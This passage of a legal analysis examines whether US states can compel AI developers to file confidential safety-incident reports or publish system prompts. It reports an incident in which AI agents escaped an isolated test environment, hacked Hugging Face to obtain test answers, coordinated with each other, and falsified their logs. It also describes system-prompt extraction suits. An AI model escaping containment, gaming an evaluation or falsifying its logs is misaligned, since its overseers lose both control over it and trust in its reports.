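A state can almost certainly require a developer to report a safety incident to a regulator in confidence. The developer does not have to say anything to the public, and its trade secrets can remain protected if the regulator keeps them confidential. The requirement becomes harder to defend if the regulator publishes the report or makes the developer give opinions as well as describe what happened.

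### A hedge fund that would not tell its regulator

Investment managers who control at least $100 million of certain securities must list their holdings for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) every quarter. The SEC publishes the lists unless it grants an exemption or confidential treatment. Full Value Advisors, a hedge fund that bought stakes in companies to influence their management, feared that publicity would push up the price of shares it was still buying. It asked for secrecy but refused to show its holdings even to the SEC, which needed to see them to judge the request.

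In *Full Value Advisors, LLC v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2011), Judge Janice Rogers Brown of the D.C. Circuit treated disclosure to the SEC separately from disclosure to the public. She found the fund's objection to publication premature because the SEC might still agree to secrecy. She rejected its objection to telling the SEC, comparing the filing to an income tax return and asking only whether showing the SEC the information was a "rational means" of deciding what deserved protection. That test is easier for the government to meet than even *Zauderer* review.

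The takings claim failed too. A trade secret keeps its value when the owner gives it to someone who is required to protect it, so the fund had lost nothing. The filing rules also predated the fund's $100 million portfolio, so the fund could not reasonably have expected to escape them. A developer that first crosses SB 53's thresholds in 2027 would be in much the same position. The Supreme Court declined to hear the fund's appeal (Stride, 2011, *Fund's Disclosure Fight Falls Short In Supreme Court*).

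But Brown's ruling in *Full Value* relied partly on the special treatment of securities regulation, and it does not bind courts in California. According to the blog post *name and shame no more* (2014), the same court worried three years later, in an early ruling in the "conflict free" minerals case, that Congress could use the "securities" label to make companies disclose their directors' political ideologies.

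The Ninth Circuit has not adopted a comparable rule, and it applied strict scrutiny to the design code's risk assessments even though they went only to the state. But those assessments required businesses to give opinions, whereas a developer that reports the copying of its model weights is stating a fact.

### When telling the state does the damage

A reporting requirement can be unconstitutional even if the reports are confidential. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), California required charities to give the Attorney General the names and addresses of their largest donors. Six justices held the requirement invalid on its face, because people may stop giving to an unpopular cause if they fear exposure, even when only the state learns their names. The fear was reasonable, since the Attorney General's office had accidentally posted nearly 2,000 of the confidential forms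 online.

The Court applied "exacting scrutiny," which requires the state to show that the disclosure is substantially related to an important interest and to tailor the demand narrowly. California failed the tailoring requirement because it collected donor lists from tens of thousands of charities a year but rarely used them to investigate fraud.

New Jersey's Attorney General raised the issue again when he subpoenaed the names, addresses, telephone numbers and employers of donors to First Choice, a religious pregnancy center. According to Religion Clause's *Pregnancy Resource Center Has Standing to Challenge Subpoena for Donor Records* (2026), he planned to ask a sample of them whether they had wrongly believed the center provided abortions.

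On April 29, 2026, the Supreme Court held unanimously that the subpoena had already injured First Choice by discouraging donors, although no court had yet enforced it (Greenfield, Henthorne and colleagues, *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport*, 2026). Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote of the Attorney General's arguments, "Some are old, some are new, but none succeeds" (Bloomberg Government, *Supreme Court Sides With Anti-Abortion Centers in Subpoena Fight*, 2026). The holding concerned standing, so it let First Choice sue in federal court early but did not finally settle whether New Jersey could have the donors' names.

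Both cases protect people who join together for a cause, and an ordinary incident report names no donors or members. A developer's fear of losing customers is not a burden on association. New York's ownership statement is slightly more open to challenge, because a privately held developer must name everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it, but most investors buy shares to make money, not to join a cause. A developer would have a much stronger objection if a regulator demanded the names of a nonprofit AI laboratory's donors, or of employees who had signed an internal letter against releasing a model.

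*Americans for Prosperity* also gives regulators a reason to collect only what they will use. A duty to report incidents fits that principle well because it applies only after something has gone wrong. The quarterly summaries of risks from internal use are due even when nothing has gone wrong, so a state defending them should be able to show that its officials read them.

### Searches and self-incrimination

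The Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches also protects business records. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a city rule that made hotels show their guest registers to the police on demand, because owners who refused could be jailed without a chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand first. The Court left the duty to keep the registers in place. It also read the exception for "closely regulated" industries narrowly, naming only liquor, firearms, mining and junkyards. Courts are unlikely to add AI development to that list soon.

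In *Airbnb v. City of New York* (2019), a federal trial judge in Manhattan relied on *Patel* to suspend a law that would have made home-rental sites hand over data on all their New York hosts every month. The judge objected mainly to the breadth of the demand. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court let the government require banks to report large cash transactions, because the law specified the information and the government had a legitimate use for it. An incident report looks more like those bank reports than the Airbnb data, because it covers one event.

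The Fourth Amendment would matter more if regulators gained stronger powers. SB 53 does not let officials enter a developer's offices or search its servers. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues that agencies should be able to investigate because companies' short reports leave out so much. A subpoena that the developer can contest before complying would probably satisfy *Patel*, but a surprise demand for logs, with a fine for any delay, probably would not.

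A company cannot use the privilege against self-incrimination to avoid reporting an incident, because the Supreme Court held in 1906 that corporations do not have that privilege. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the Court held that an employee who keeps a company's records must produce them even if they incriminate him, though prosecutors may not use his act of handing them over as evidence against him. An engineer can still refuse to answer questions about her own conduct, but the company must then find someone else to write the report.

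SB 53 doesn't give developers immunity for what they report, so the Attorney General could use an honest report as evidence in a penalty suit. That gives developers a reason to decide that an incident doesn't have to be reported. This is a weakness in the law's design, but it isn't a constitutional problem.

### Crashes and faulty products

Two federal systems show how differently a regulator can treat the reports it receives.

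In 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration issued a Standing General Order requiring companies that make or operate automated vehicles or certain driver-assistance systems to report qualifying crashes. A company had to report such a crash if the automated or driver-assistance system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before it, regardless of who was at fault. The version that took effect in June 2025 gave companies five days to report the most serious crashes.

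The agency published most of the data. Companies could claim confidentiality only for the version of the system, whether the vehicle was in the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. Tesla routinely claimed confidentiality for the written account, so readers could learn the date and the damage but little about what the car had done.

This design requires companies to report almost no opinions. A company can check its logs to see whether the system was on, and it need not say what caused the crash. Regulators can check the answers too. In 2023 a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet in San Francisco, and Cruise left the dragging out of its reports. The company later paid a $1.5 million civil penalty and a $500,000 criminal fine.

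Consumer product law requires companies to use more judgment. A company must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours once it has information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or poses an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. The company may first take up to ten working days to investigate, and it may deny in its report that the product is defective. Courts enforce this standard even though it is loose. In *United States v. Mirama Enterprises* (2004), the Ninth Circuit upheld a penalty against a company that had delayed reporting juicers that shattered in use.

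In return, the commission generally cannot publish such a report unless it has begun formal proceedings, accepted a settlement to fix the problem, obtained the company's consent, or found that public health and safety require publication. The Supreme Court held in *Consumer Product Safety Commission v. GTE Sylvania* (1980) that the statute's limits on publicity also apply to federal public-records requests.

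The AI laws are closer to the product-safety model, since they require judgments from developers and don't make the reports public. A state that wanted to publish individual AI incidents would have a stronger constitutional case if it followed the crash order and required only the facts of each incident.

### Facts and judgments in an AI incident report

California's form, like New York's, must cover the date, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, whether the incident involved internal use of the model, and the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident. The first three are facts, but the last requires the developer to apply a definition that all three states share.

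| Reportable event | What the developer can look up | What it has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Access to, alteration of or theft of weights, resulting in death or injury | Who got in, what they took, who was hurt | Whether the breach led to the injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass | Deaths, injuries, property damage | Whether the model materially contributed |
| Loss of control of a model, causing death or injury | What the model did, who was hurt | What counts as losing control; the cause |
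| A model's deception of its developer, outside a test designed to provoke it | Logs, the purpose of the test | Whether the conduct was deceptive; whether it shows materially increased catastrophic risk |

Most of these are professional judgments about cause, like those doctors make when they report suspected child abuse. Requiring them in a confidential report is unlikely to trigger strict scrutiny. The last entry is the most doubtful because "materially increased catastrophic risk" resembles the forecasts that make the public risk summaries vulnerable, but the developer is still explaining one event to an emergency agency.

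Vagueness may be the better objection. A large developer faces a penalty for failing to report, even though two competent safety teams could disagree about whether a model deceived anyone. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* reduces the problem a little by preserving a large developer's right to argue that another person or factor caused the harm. New York's new office could also use its rulemaking power to give examples of what to report. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out that California's agency has no comparable general power.

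### The breach that did not count

The definition had its first public test in July 2026. In an isolated environment with no internet access, OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could carry out cyberattacks. Agents built on the models broke out through a previously unknown software flaw and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets, to get the answers to OpenAI's test. According to Mission Local, about 1,200 agents found a message board that the agents were using to communicate, and 700 joined the attack.

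Nobody was physically hurt, so only the deception category could apply. Arnold and Llerena analyzed whether it did soon after the breach. The models had arguably deceived OpenAI, but public reports did not show whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. The test was designed to elicit hacking, though not hacking of a real company. The increase in catastrophic risk looked hardest to prove. Arnold and Llerena concluded that the state laws arguably did not require a report.

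California agreed, and an official from its Office of Emergency Services testified at a legislative hearing on August 10 that the breach "did not meet the threshold." Later that month, the research groups METR and Redwood Research reported that agents had falsified parts of their own activity logs. The state had reached its conclusion without this strong evidence of deception, which came out only because OpenAI chose to let investigators in. California's Attorney General has since announced his own investigation.

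Arnold and Llerena observe that a developer has to report an incident only if it shows increased risk, but officials may need the report to find out whether it does. Arnold and Llerena would require reports of unexpected events, dangerous capabilities and security failures, whether or not anyone can prove deception. OpenAI has asked California to expand the safeguards in SB 53 (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). In November, the state published recommendations, not yet law, for broader incident reporting, independent testing and emergency shutdowns (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*).

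A broader reporting duty could be easier to defend than the present one. A developer can check whether a model gained unauthorized access to an outside computer, and can report it without giving an opinion about the risk of catastrophe. The state would receive more reports, with less compelled opinion in each.

### What if the report gets out?

Both California and New York exempt incident reports from their public-records laws. The California Legislature justified its exemption by finding that publicity could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. But such an exemption normally lets a California agency withhold a record without forbidding its release. SB 53 requires officials to "strongly consider" trade secrets before they forward a report, while New York's office only "may consider" them. Neither clause is as firm as the restrictions on the product-safety commission.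 This matters because under *Monsanto* a company's best takings claim depends on an explicit promise of confidentiality. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes California's reporting portal as confidential, which helps a developer's case, but that description does not have the force of a statute.

New York's exemption also has an odd cross-reference. It covers internal-use risk assessments reported under section 1421, but the duty to send them is in section 1422. A court would probably treat this as a drafting error, though a journalist might challenge that reading.

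State public-records exemptions do not bind federal agencies. If California forwards a report to a federal agency, anyone can request it under the federal Freedom of Information Act, and the developer would have to rely on that act's exemption for confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that the exemption applies at least where the owner customarily keeps the information private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. A developer should therefore mark confidential information and ask for that assurance before California forwards the report.

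A single leak would not make the reporting law unconstitutional, but a policy of publishing every report would change the First Amendment analysis, because the decision in *Full Value* depended heavily on the SEC keeping the disclosures secret. If a state published the reports, a court in California would ask whether they are commercial speech under *Stolfi*. It is doubtful that a report about an unreleased model would qualify. The state would also need a process for redacting trade secrets that gives developers notice before publication and time to sue.

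### Stolen weights, from first notice to public summary

Suppose a large developer that sells access to its frontier model in California and New York discovers in 2028 that hackers have copied the model's weights. If nobody has been hurt as a result, the developer does not have to report the theft to either state's AI office.

The original RAISE Act text from the New York State Senate would have covered this case, because it included theft of weights that gave "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm. A 2026 amendment replaced that text. SB 53's whistleblower provisions also use a wider definition, which includes theft that causes loss of property, but they don't create a duty to report. A publicly traded developer may have to tell investors before it tells the AI regulators, because SEC rules adopted in 2023 generally require a public filing within four business days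 after a company decides that a cyberattack is material.

The developer could report the theft to the states voluntarily, but the report might become public. The public records exemptions cover reports of a "critical safety incident," and a theft without injury isn't one. Other exemptions for trade secrets and security might apply, but a cautious lawyer would ask about them before the developer sent the report.

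On April 20, someone uses an altered copy of the model to shut down a hospital's computers, and two patients are injured. Investigators trace the attack to the stolen weights and tell the developer on the morning of April 22. The developer now has enough facts to reasonably believe that the theft resulted in injury, so New York's 72-hour deadline falls on the morning of April 25. California allows 15 days. If the attackers are threatening a second hospital that night, the developer must alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

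The company may doubt that the theft caused the injuries, since the attackers might have managed with a free model. It can say so and still comply:

> On March 3 an intruder copied the weights of one model. Investigators believe an altered copy was used against a hospital on April 20, injuring two patients. We have not confirmed this and do not accept that the theft caused the injuries. The incident did not involve our internal use of the model.

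The report gives the agencies the information they need without describing how the company stores its weights. A First Amendment claim against it would be weak because the report consists of dated events and the company's own reservations, and only officials will read it. A takings claim would be even weaker because the report contains no trade secret. If New York's office later demanded a diagram of the storage system, the company should seek a written promise of confidentiality before sending it.

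California may pass an incident report to the Governor, the Legislature or a federal agency. New York may send it to other government bodies, including its Attorney General. Early in 2029, both states might report in their yearly summaries that one developer's model weights had been stolen and that the theft had led to injuries. The states would be speaking for themselves, so the summaries would not compel the developer to speak.

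Readers may still be able to identify the company, because few companies train models this large and newspapers will have covered the hospital. Aggregating reports cannot hide an incident when there is only one. If readers do identify the company, it has little constitutional recourse, because the Supreme Court held in *Paul v. Davis* (1976) that damage to reputation alone does not deprive anyone of liberty or property. It would have a better claim if a summary revealed how the company protected its weights, but both statutes forbid the agencies from publishing information that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity.

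## Can a state make developers reveal their system prompts?

A law requiring developers to publish their complete system prompts would face a stronger First Amendment objection than one covering training data or test scores. Parts of a prompt are plain product information, such as which models a company sells, but others can record the company's view of how a chatbot should discuss an election, a president or the company itself. No court has ruled on such a requirement, and no US statute appears to impose one.

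### What a prompt contains

A system prompt is mostly ordinary prose. The one in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), dated November 9, names the company's current models, lists the settings a user can switch on, and tells the chatbot, Claude, where to send people with billing questions. Other instructions are about style. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) tells the model to use "the minimum formatting needed for clarity" and to avoid the word "genuinely."

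The same documents cover contested topics. Claude should be "cautious about sharing personal opinions on currently contested political topics," and if a user asks for a one-sided argument, it should end with the opposing views. One passage of the Opus 5 prompt concerns Anthropic's own dealings with the government. In June 2026, the company suspended two models for almost three weeks to comply with federal export controls. If asked, Claude should confirm this but treat the controls "like any other current political topic" and offer no opinion.

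Many instructions are harder to classify. For example, Anthropic tells Claude not to draw well-known cartoon characters. This instruction is partly a limit on the product and partly the result of a cautious reading of copyright law.

xAI's prompts for its chatbot Grok have been more openly political. In February 2025, users noticed a line telling Grok to ignore sources that said Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. A company cofounder, Igor Babuschkin, blamed an employee who had added it without asking anyone, according to Fortune (2025). In May, someone made another unauthorized change, and Grok began repeating claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI then promised to publish its prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, in a statement reprinted by VentureBeat. By July the instructions told Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased," as Fortune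 reported.

Lines in a system prompt can change a chatbot's politics within days. The Decoder summarizes a New York Times analysis of Grok's answers in July. On July 8, Grok answered that there were "potentially infinite" genders. On July 11, after xAI instructed it to be more independent and not to trust the mainstream media blindly, it called that idea "subjective fluff" and answered that there were two. A version for businesses without these edits gave much more neutral answers. The public has good reason to want to see prompts that can have this effect, but the effect is also a good reason to call them editorial.

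### Who publishes prompts, and who might have to

The Future of Life Institute's *System Prompt Transparency* (2025) compared eight large developers in November 2025 and found that only Anthropic and xAI published the prompts of their leading chatbots, both incompletely. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company publishes only the version used in some chats with web search turned off. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) points out that it doesn't publish the prompts for its coding and office products either.

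xAI's gap was more embarrassing. In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic remarks, and the company partly blamed a line telling it not to be afraid to offend "people who are politically correct." That line did not appear in the history of its published prompts, as Willison (2025), in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, noticed. A state could use this episode to explain why voluntary publication isn't enough.

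Most chatbot bills don't require developers to reveal their system prompts. *Common Chatbot Provisions* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) compares bills in which "transparency" generally means telling users that they are talking to a machine. The *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026), a bipartisan House bill, would have the Federal Trade Commission write disclosure rules for large models. Among many other things, the rules would cover a company's efforts to align its model with standards that may include a "model specification," a description of how the model should behave. The bill does not mention system prompts, though the commission might try to interpret "model specification" to include them. The bill allows redactions for security but has no redaction clause for trade secrets.

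A U.S. Senate bill, the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (RISE Act), would give developers immunity from some lawsuits over their models' errors when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use the models for clients. To qualify, a developer would have to publish its model card and model specification, including the system prompt. It could redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each redaction in writing.

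In *AI Transparency*, a brief for the America First Policy Institute, Burtell and Mahmood (2026) propose that Congress require the largest developers to publish a "system specification" covering intended values and policies on different kinds of content. They want Americans to know where a chatbot's "ideological dial" is set, but they don't want the government to set it.

Developers that sign the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice agree to include the system prompt in a report on each model. The report goes to the regulator, not the public.

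### The editor's instructions

A developer would start with Justice Elena Kagan's explanation in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) of how the First Amendment applies to a social media feed. A platform that selects and ranks other people's posts under its own content standards is making an expressive product, much as a newspaper does when it chooses articles. A state may not interfere with those choices just because it wants a better balance of views.

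In *AI + 1A*, a paper for the advocacy group TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) argues that this protection covers a developer's choices about training data, alignment objectives and guardrails. A prompt fits the theory better than training data does, because people write it and it often contains explicit instructions for how the product should handle a subject. On this view, making a developer publish its prompt is like making a newspaper publish its editor's memos to the staff.

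*Moody* did not settle the status of AI, though. Kagan's opinion did not address feeds whose algorithms respond only to what users do, without any content standards of the platform's own. Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined her opinion but asked in a concurrence whether a human being has made an expressive choice if a company simply tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and the tool determines what is hateful. Justice Samuel Alito raised a similar doubt about algorithms whose own programmers can't explain their decisions. Those doubts are serious for an AI answer that nobody at the company foresaw, but they matter less for an instruction that an employee wrote.

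The Florida and Texas laws in *Moody* would also have changed what platforms displayed, whereas a disclosure law would not change the prompt or the chatbot's answers. A developer that wants to keep its instructions private therefore needs cases about intrusion into the editorial process.

The leading case, *Herbert v. Lando* (1979), went against the press. Anthony Herbert, a retired Army officer who had accused his superiors of covering up war crimes in Vietnam, sued CBS over a *60 Minutes* report that cast doubt on his story. As a public figure, he had to prove that the journalists knew the report was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. The producer, Barry Lando, refused to answer questions about why he had pursued some leads and not others, and what he had told the presenter about which material to include. The Supreme Court held that he had to answer, because Herbert could hardly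 prove what the journalists believed without asking them.

But Justice Byron White added that no law exposed the editorial process to examination "merely to satisfy curiosity or to serve some general end," and that such a law would not survive constitutional scrutiny. Although this remark is dicta and concerns the press, it is the best sentence a developer could quote, because a duty to post every prompt online serves that kind of general end.

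*Herbert* also means that a developer would probably have to hand over a prompt if someone suing because a chatbot defamed them sought it as evidence. The judge could keep the prompt confidential.

*Washington Post v. McManus* (2019) involved a statute closer to a modern disclosure law. After Russian interference in the 2016 election, Maryland required websites that sold political advertisements and had at least 100,000 monthly visitors to post who had bought each advertisement and for how much. They also had to keep records for state election officials to inspect, including a copy of each ad and a description of its audience. Several newspapers sued, and the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Maryland, found both duties probably unconstitutional as applied to the newspapers.

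Judge J. Harvie Wilkinson thought the law failed even exacting scrutiny, the test later used for California's donor lists. The law singled out political speech and put the burden on publishers instead of the people buying the advertisements. That made political advertisements less attractive to carry, and Google stopped accepting them in Maryland. The law was also a poor fit for its purpose, since Russian operatives had relied mostly on unpaid posts. Wilkinson was uneasy about officials inspecting a newsroom's records at all.

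The case helps a developer because Maryland lost even though its law required facts rather than opinions, and it lost on the confidential records too. But the ruling covered only news publishers, and a law about all system prompts would not single out political ones. A developer would have to show that publication discourages it from speaking, as Maryland's law discouraged political advertisements. It might argue that it would tell its chatbot to avoid subjects like abortion or Gaza if critics could read every instruction on them. Or it could train the behavior into the model instead, which would leave no instruction to publish and also defeat the law's purpose.

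### Are a chatbot's answers speech?

The comparison with an editor works best if the chatbot's answers are themselves protected speech. Trial courts have only begun to consider this.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of a chatbot after her 14-year-old son killed himself. The company argued that the First Amendment barred her claims. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal trial court in Orlando, wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech (AEI, *Is Chatbot Output Speech?*, 2025). She did let the company assert its users' right to receive that output, according to Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot*.

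She refused before either side had presented evidence. *The Listener's First Amendment* notes that the case settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed it. The article contrasts the case with *Walters v. OpenAI*, in which a Georgia radio host sued because ChatGPT had falsely linked him to embezzlement. The state judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, applying ordinary defamation law as if the output were a publisher's speech. Neither ruling binds other courts.

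Civil liberties groups thought Conway was wrong. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) warned that without First Amendment protection the government would have "almost limitless power" over what AI systems may tell people. The digital-rights group EFF argued that judges were overlooking the human choices behind a chatbot's words. Lyons (2026) concludes in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* that many outputs are protected.

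Garcia's lawyers argued that words are speech only if a person means to communicate something with them. They cited a 1983 appeals court decision about Blackie, a cat whose owners charged the public to hear him talk. The judges declined to hear a claim that the city had violated Blackie's freedom of speech, and added that he could "clearly speak for himself," in a passage quoted by the National Constitution Center.

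The cat is a fair comparison for a chatbot's unplanned remarks but a poor one for its prompt, which people wrote. Making a company publish its prompt would therefore compel speech even if Conway is right that outputs aren't speech. But in that case the prompt looks less like an editor's memo and more like a machine's settings, and a court could more easily treat it as product information.

### An existing document about a product

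The state would reply that it is asking for a document the developer has already written. The design-code law required companies to predict harm to children, but a developer can publish its prompt without forming a new view. For example, if the prompt has no instruction about abortion, the developer doesn't have to publish anything on the subject.

A prompt also controls how the product behaves. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit held that computer code is speech but gave the government more room to regulate what the code does. A prompt in plain English is likewise both speech and functional, although publishing it reveals its words as well as its function.

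The state could also argue that a system prompt serves partly as a chatbot's content standards. Two appeals courts would have let Florida and Texas make platforms publish similar standards, but the Supreme Court set those decisions aside in *Moody*.

The argument that system prompts already exist is good but incomplete. It shows only that the state wouldn't be making the company invent an opinion. Forced disclosure of existing documents, such as donor lists or an editor's memos, can still raise First Amendment problems. AB 587 required social media companies to report on their existing policies, but California still lost in *X Corp. v. Bonta* because the reports would reveal political opinions.

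The better distinction is that California picked the topics in AB 587, while a law covering the whole prompt would ask about nothing in particular. In New York, a court following *Volokh* might find that enough. A court in California would probably notice that some lines state opinions however neutral the request is, and might divide the prompt roughly like this:

| Instruction | Kind | Likely treatment in the Ninth Circuit |
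|---|---|---|
| Send billing questions to the support site | Product information | Commercial speech |
| Use little formatting | Style | Commercial speech, though the state would struggle to say who needs to know |
| Take a child's medicine dose from the label, never from memory | Safety rule | Probably commercial speech |
| Follow a one-sided argument with opposing views | Editorial policy | Strict scrutiny is a real risk |
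| Assume that media viewpoints are biased | Opinion about the press | Strict scrutiny is likely |

A legislature could exempt instructions about political and social questions, but those are the ones most people want to read. Burtell and Mahmood want to expose ideological settings, and a law passed for their reasons would look a lot like AB 587. The system specification they propose would also require a company without a written account of its "intended values" to write one.

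Even for the ordinary lines of a prompt, the state needs a reason other than curiosity to require disclosure. It has a strong reason when a prompt tells the model to promote the developer's or an advertiser's products without telling the user. Disclosing those instructions would prevent deception, so the requirement would qualify for *Zauderer* review even on the narrow reading. The state has a weaker reason to require the whole prompt, since training also shapes a model's answers and a reader can't predict them from the prompt alone. A prompt can help explain a sudden change in a model's answers, as it did with Grok. That might more easily justify requiring a developer to give a regulator the relevant version after an incident than requiring it to publish every version.

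Some lines in a system prompt could also help people get around a model's safeguards. Anthropic instructs Claude not to explain where the limit is when it refuses a request for child-safety reasons, because that would teach people to rephrase. Anthropic publishes that instruction, but a state would be wise to let developers withhold security-sensitive lines, as SB 53 does for safety frameworks.

### Can something a chatbot reveals be a secret?

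Developers that keep their prompts private might also claim that a duty to publish them amounts to a taking of a trade secret. That claim is harder to defend when the product can sometimes reveal the prompt to a customer.

In February 2025, OpenEvidence, which makes an AI tool for doctors, sued its rival Pathway Medical in federal court in Massachusetts, alleging that Pathway had used stolen medical credentials to get into the tool and obtain its system prompt (Bloomberg Law's *Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit* (2025)). The complaint, as quoted by JD Supra, called a prompt "the constitutional framework" of a language model and an extremely valuable asset.

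Pathway moved to dismiss the case in June. It argued that OpenEvidence had not identified a trade secret, and that questioning a product through its public interface is lawful reverse engineering. The reverse engineering defense is strong if the facts support it. OpenEvidence amended its complaint in August. That month Doximity, which OpenEvidence had sued separately, announced that it was buying Pathway.

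The judge never ruled on the trade-secret claim. OpenEvidence dropped the case without prejudice on October 23, 2025, so it could sue again, and said it would press the same allegations against Doximity (Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025)). About a week later, it settled a third suit, against Veracity Health (Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025)).

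The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) asks whether details that a model freely provides can still qualify as a trade secret. Nathan and colleagues use the statute's wording and ask whether a prompt is "readily ascertainable" by proper means. The answer probably depends on how the prompt got out. It is no longer secret if users have posted an accurate copy all over the internet, but the owner has a much better case if a single competitor got it by lying about its identity. In *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), the Eleventh Circuit held that copying a huge number of insurance quotes from a public website could be improper, even though anyone could look up a single quote.

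The owner's precautions have to be reasonable but not perfect. A developer could point to terms of service that forbid extraction, filters that block it, and limits on which employees can read the prompt. xAI would have trouble making this argument about Grok, because Babuschkin wrote in a post he later deleted, "We do not protect our system prompts for a reason." The company also published the prompts under a license that lets others reuse them.

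A developer that did keep its prompt secret would still need to prove a loss. Grok's instructions changed at least twice in one week of July 2025, and few rivals would pay much for an outdated version. A specialized product like OpenEvidence's has a stronger claim, since its prompt may contain months of work on how to answer doctors. A state could avoid most of these claims by letting developers redact trade secrets, or by asking for a description of the instructions instead of the exact text. But writing a description takes judgment, so requiring one revives some of the compelled-opinion problem that requiring the existing text avoids.

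### When the government is the customer

A government that buys a chatbot has more freedom to ask how it works. On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed an order against "woke AI" in federal agencies. It requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The second bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

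The order told the Office of Management and Budget to write agency guidance that would let vendors meet the duty to be open about ideological judgments "through disclosure of the LLM's system prompt," among other documents (Federal Register, 2025). The office issued the guidance in December 2025. Under it, agencies ask for basics such as a model card and an acceptable-use policy, and may seek more detail, including about system prompts, when they need it.

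A disclosure requirement in a government contract differs from a general mandate because a developer can decline the contract. The government also needs to know what it is buying. An agency that uses a chatbot to answer questions about benefits has an obvious reason to check for hidden instructions to discourage claims. The agency can read the prompt under a confidentiality clause, and a company that agrees to those terms would struggle to call the disclosure a taking.

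Still, under the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, the government may not use a benefit to make people give up a constitutional right, even if it could have refused the benefit altogether. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Supreme Court let the government fund family-planning projects on the condition that they not counsel patients about abortion, because the government was deciding what its own program would do. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Court struck down a rule requiring groups that received federal money to fight HIV abroad to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. That condition went beyond the funded program and made the groups profess a belief as their own.

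Under *Rust*, an agency can demand to see the prompt of a chatbot it is buying. It can probably also require that chatbot to be neutral, since the vendor can write a separate prompt for its government product and leave its public one unchanged. But if an agency refused to deal with any company whose consumer chatbot had a liberal or conservative prompt, it would be using its purchasing power to influence what the public hears, and the vendor could rely on the 2013 case.

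An existing contractor has further protection. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Court held that a county could not end a trash hauler's contract simply because he had criticized its officials. It did not decide whether bidders for new contracts have the same protection, so a developer that shows an agency its prompt and then loses its bid over a line about politics would have a less certain claim.

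States can also make disclosure a condition of their own purchases. A school system could buy only chatbots whose system prompts parents can read, and a vendor that objected could sell elsewhere. The condition would be harder to defend if the state also demanded the prompts the vendor uses for all its other customers.

The RISE Act would also give the developer a choice, although it does not involve a purchase. The developer could keep its prompt private and face ordinary lawsuits, as it does now. The condition is also closely tied to the benefit, because a doctor who knows a tool's instructions can better judge when to rely on it. That is part of the bill's reason for shifting responsibility away from the developer. Immunity from lawsuits is worth more than permission to sell, which the First Circuit refused to count as a benefit in *Reilly*, so the bill would stand up better to a takings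 claim than a flat order to publish.
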